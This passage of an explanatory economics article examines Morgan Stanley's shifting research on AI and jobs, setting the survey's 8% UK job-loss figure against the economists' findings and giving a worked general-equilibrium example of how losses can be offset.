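In February, while the 8% figure was spreading, other Morgan Stanley researchers published a report with a milder message. They repeated the bank's 2025 argument that earlier technologies had changed which jobs people did but "did not replace labor", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Morgan Stanley predicts AI won’t let you retire early*. When firms adopted spreadsheets in the 1980s, for example, they needed fewer bookkeeping clerks, but analysts had time for more complex work and new financial professions appeared.

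Lichtenberg was not fully convinced, and suggested that the bank "may be telling a comforting story". He cited a paper in which the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and David Autor argue that technology designed purely for automation can make human expertise less valuable or even unnecessary. The disagreement is about whether AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for their history to be a guide. Analysts used spreadsheets to do arithmetic and interpreted the results themselves, but AI can increasingly do both.

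The February report also shows weaker benefits from AI than the survey does. By the end of 2025, only 30% of companies that the bank classed as AI adopters had reported quantifiable benefits, up from 16% a year earlier. In the first survey, more than nine in ten firms gave a figure for their productivity gain. Executives may be more willing to estimate a gain in an anonymous survey than to claim one to shareholders.

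In April, the bank's economists wrote, based mainly on American data, that AI's effect on the labour market had been "modest so far". Unemployment among people aged 22 to 27 had risen most in occupations highly exposed to AI. But Diego Anzoategui, one of the economists, told Morgan Stanley that the evidence weakened when the team used the bank's own measures of automation. Michael Gapen, the chief US economist, did not rule out that AI would break with history and replace workers on a larger scale.

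Seth Carpenter, Morgan Stanley's global chief economist, said on the bank's podcast on 1 May that labour market indicators showed "remarkably little disruption". He said industries more exposed to AI had become more productive mainly because their output had grown faster, not because people worked fewer hours.

By November, the bank's economists had moved slightly towards the survey's findings. The bank's analysis of American industries found employment falling in those most exposed to AI, but the economists described this as a "micro" effect and not a "macro" one, according to 智通财经.

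### How the survey and the economists can both be right

The economists were mostly describing the United States, where firms in the first survey reported a net job gain of 2%, so there is little conflict between their accounts and the survey on American jobs. It is harder to explain how British firms could lose 8% of their jobs to AI in a year without a similar fall in national employment.

Carpenter's answer is based on general equilibrium, economists' term for following the effects of a change through the whole economy instead of stopping at the firm where it began. Suppose a country has 1,000 workers, and 100 of them work at supermarkets that use AI. The supermarkets cut eight jobs and use the savings to lower prices. Shoppers then have more to spend on restaurant meals and home repairs, and the firms that provide them hire six people. A survey of the supermarkets would find a net loss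 of 8%, while national employment would fall by only 0.2%.

Offsetting the losses gets harder as AI spreads. If firms employing 500 of the 1,000 workers lost 8% of their jobs, or 40, other employers would have to add 38 to keep the national fall at 0.2%. Their workforce would need to grow by 7.6%, compared with 0.7% in the first case. The economists' data from 2025 and early 2026 therefore cannot rule out larger losses later.

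The savings may not all return as spending either. If the supermarkets keep their prices the same and pay the money to shareholders abroad, little of it will be spent in British restaurants. Carpenter expected central banks to cut interest rates if unemployment rose, and governments to spend more if that was not enough. But Pound Sterling Live pointed out that in May the Bank of England also faced a risk of higher inflation from energy prices, which made rate cuts more difficult.

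These points do not show that the 8% figure is accurate. Even if other firms created as many jobs as AI removed, the losses would still matter to the people who lost their jobs, because a restaurant may not want to hire a former accounts clerk, or may be in another town. Carpenter thought the main risk was that AI would destroy jobs faster than the economy could create new ones, the scenario Lord Pitkeathley had asked the government to test.
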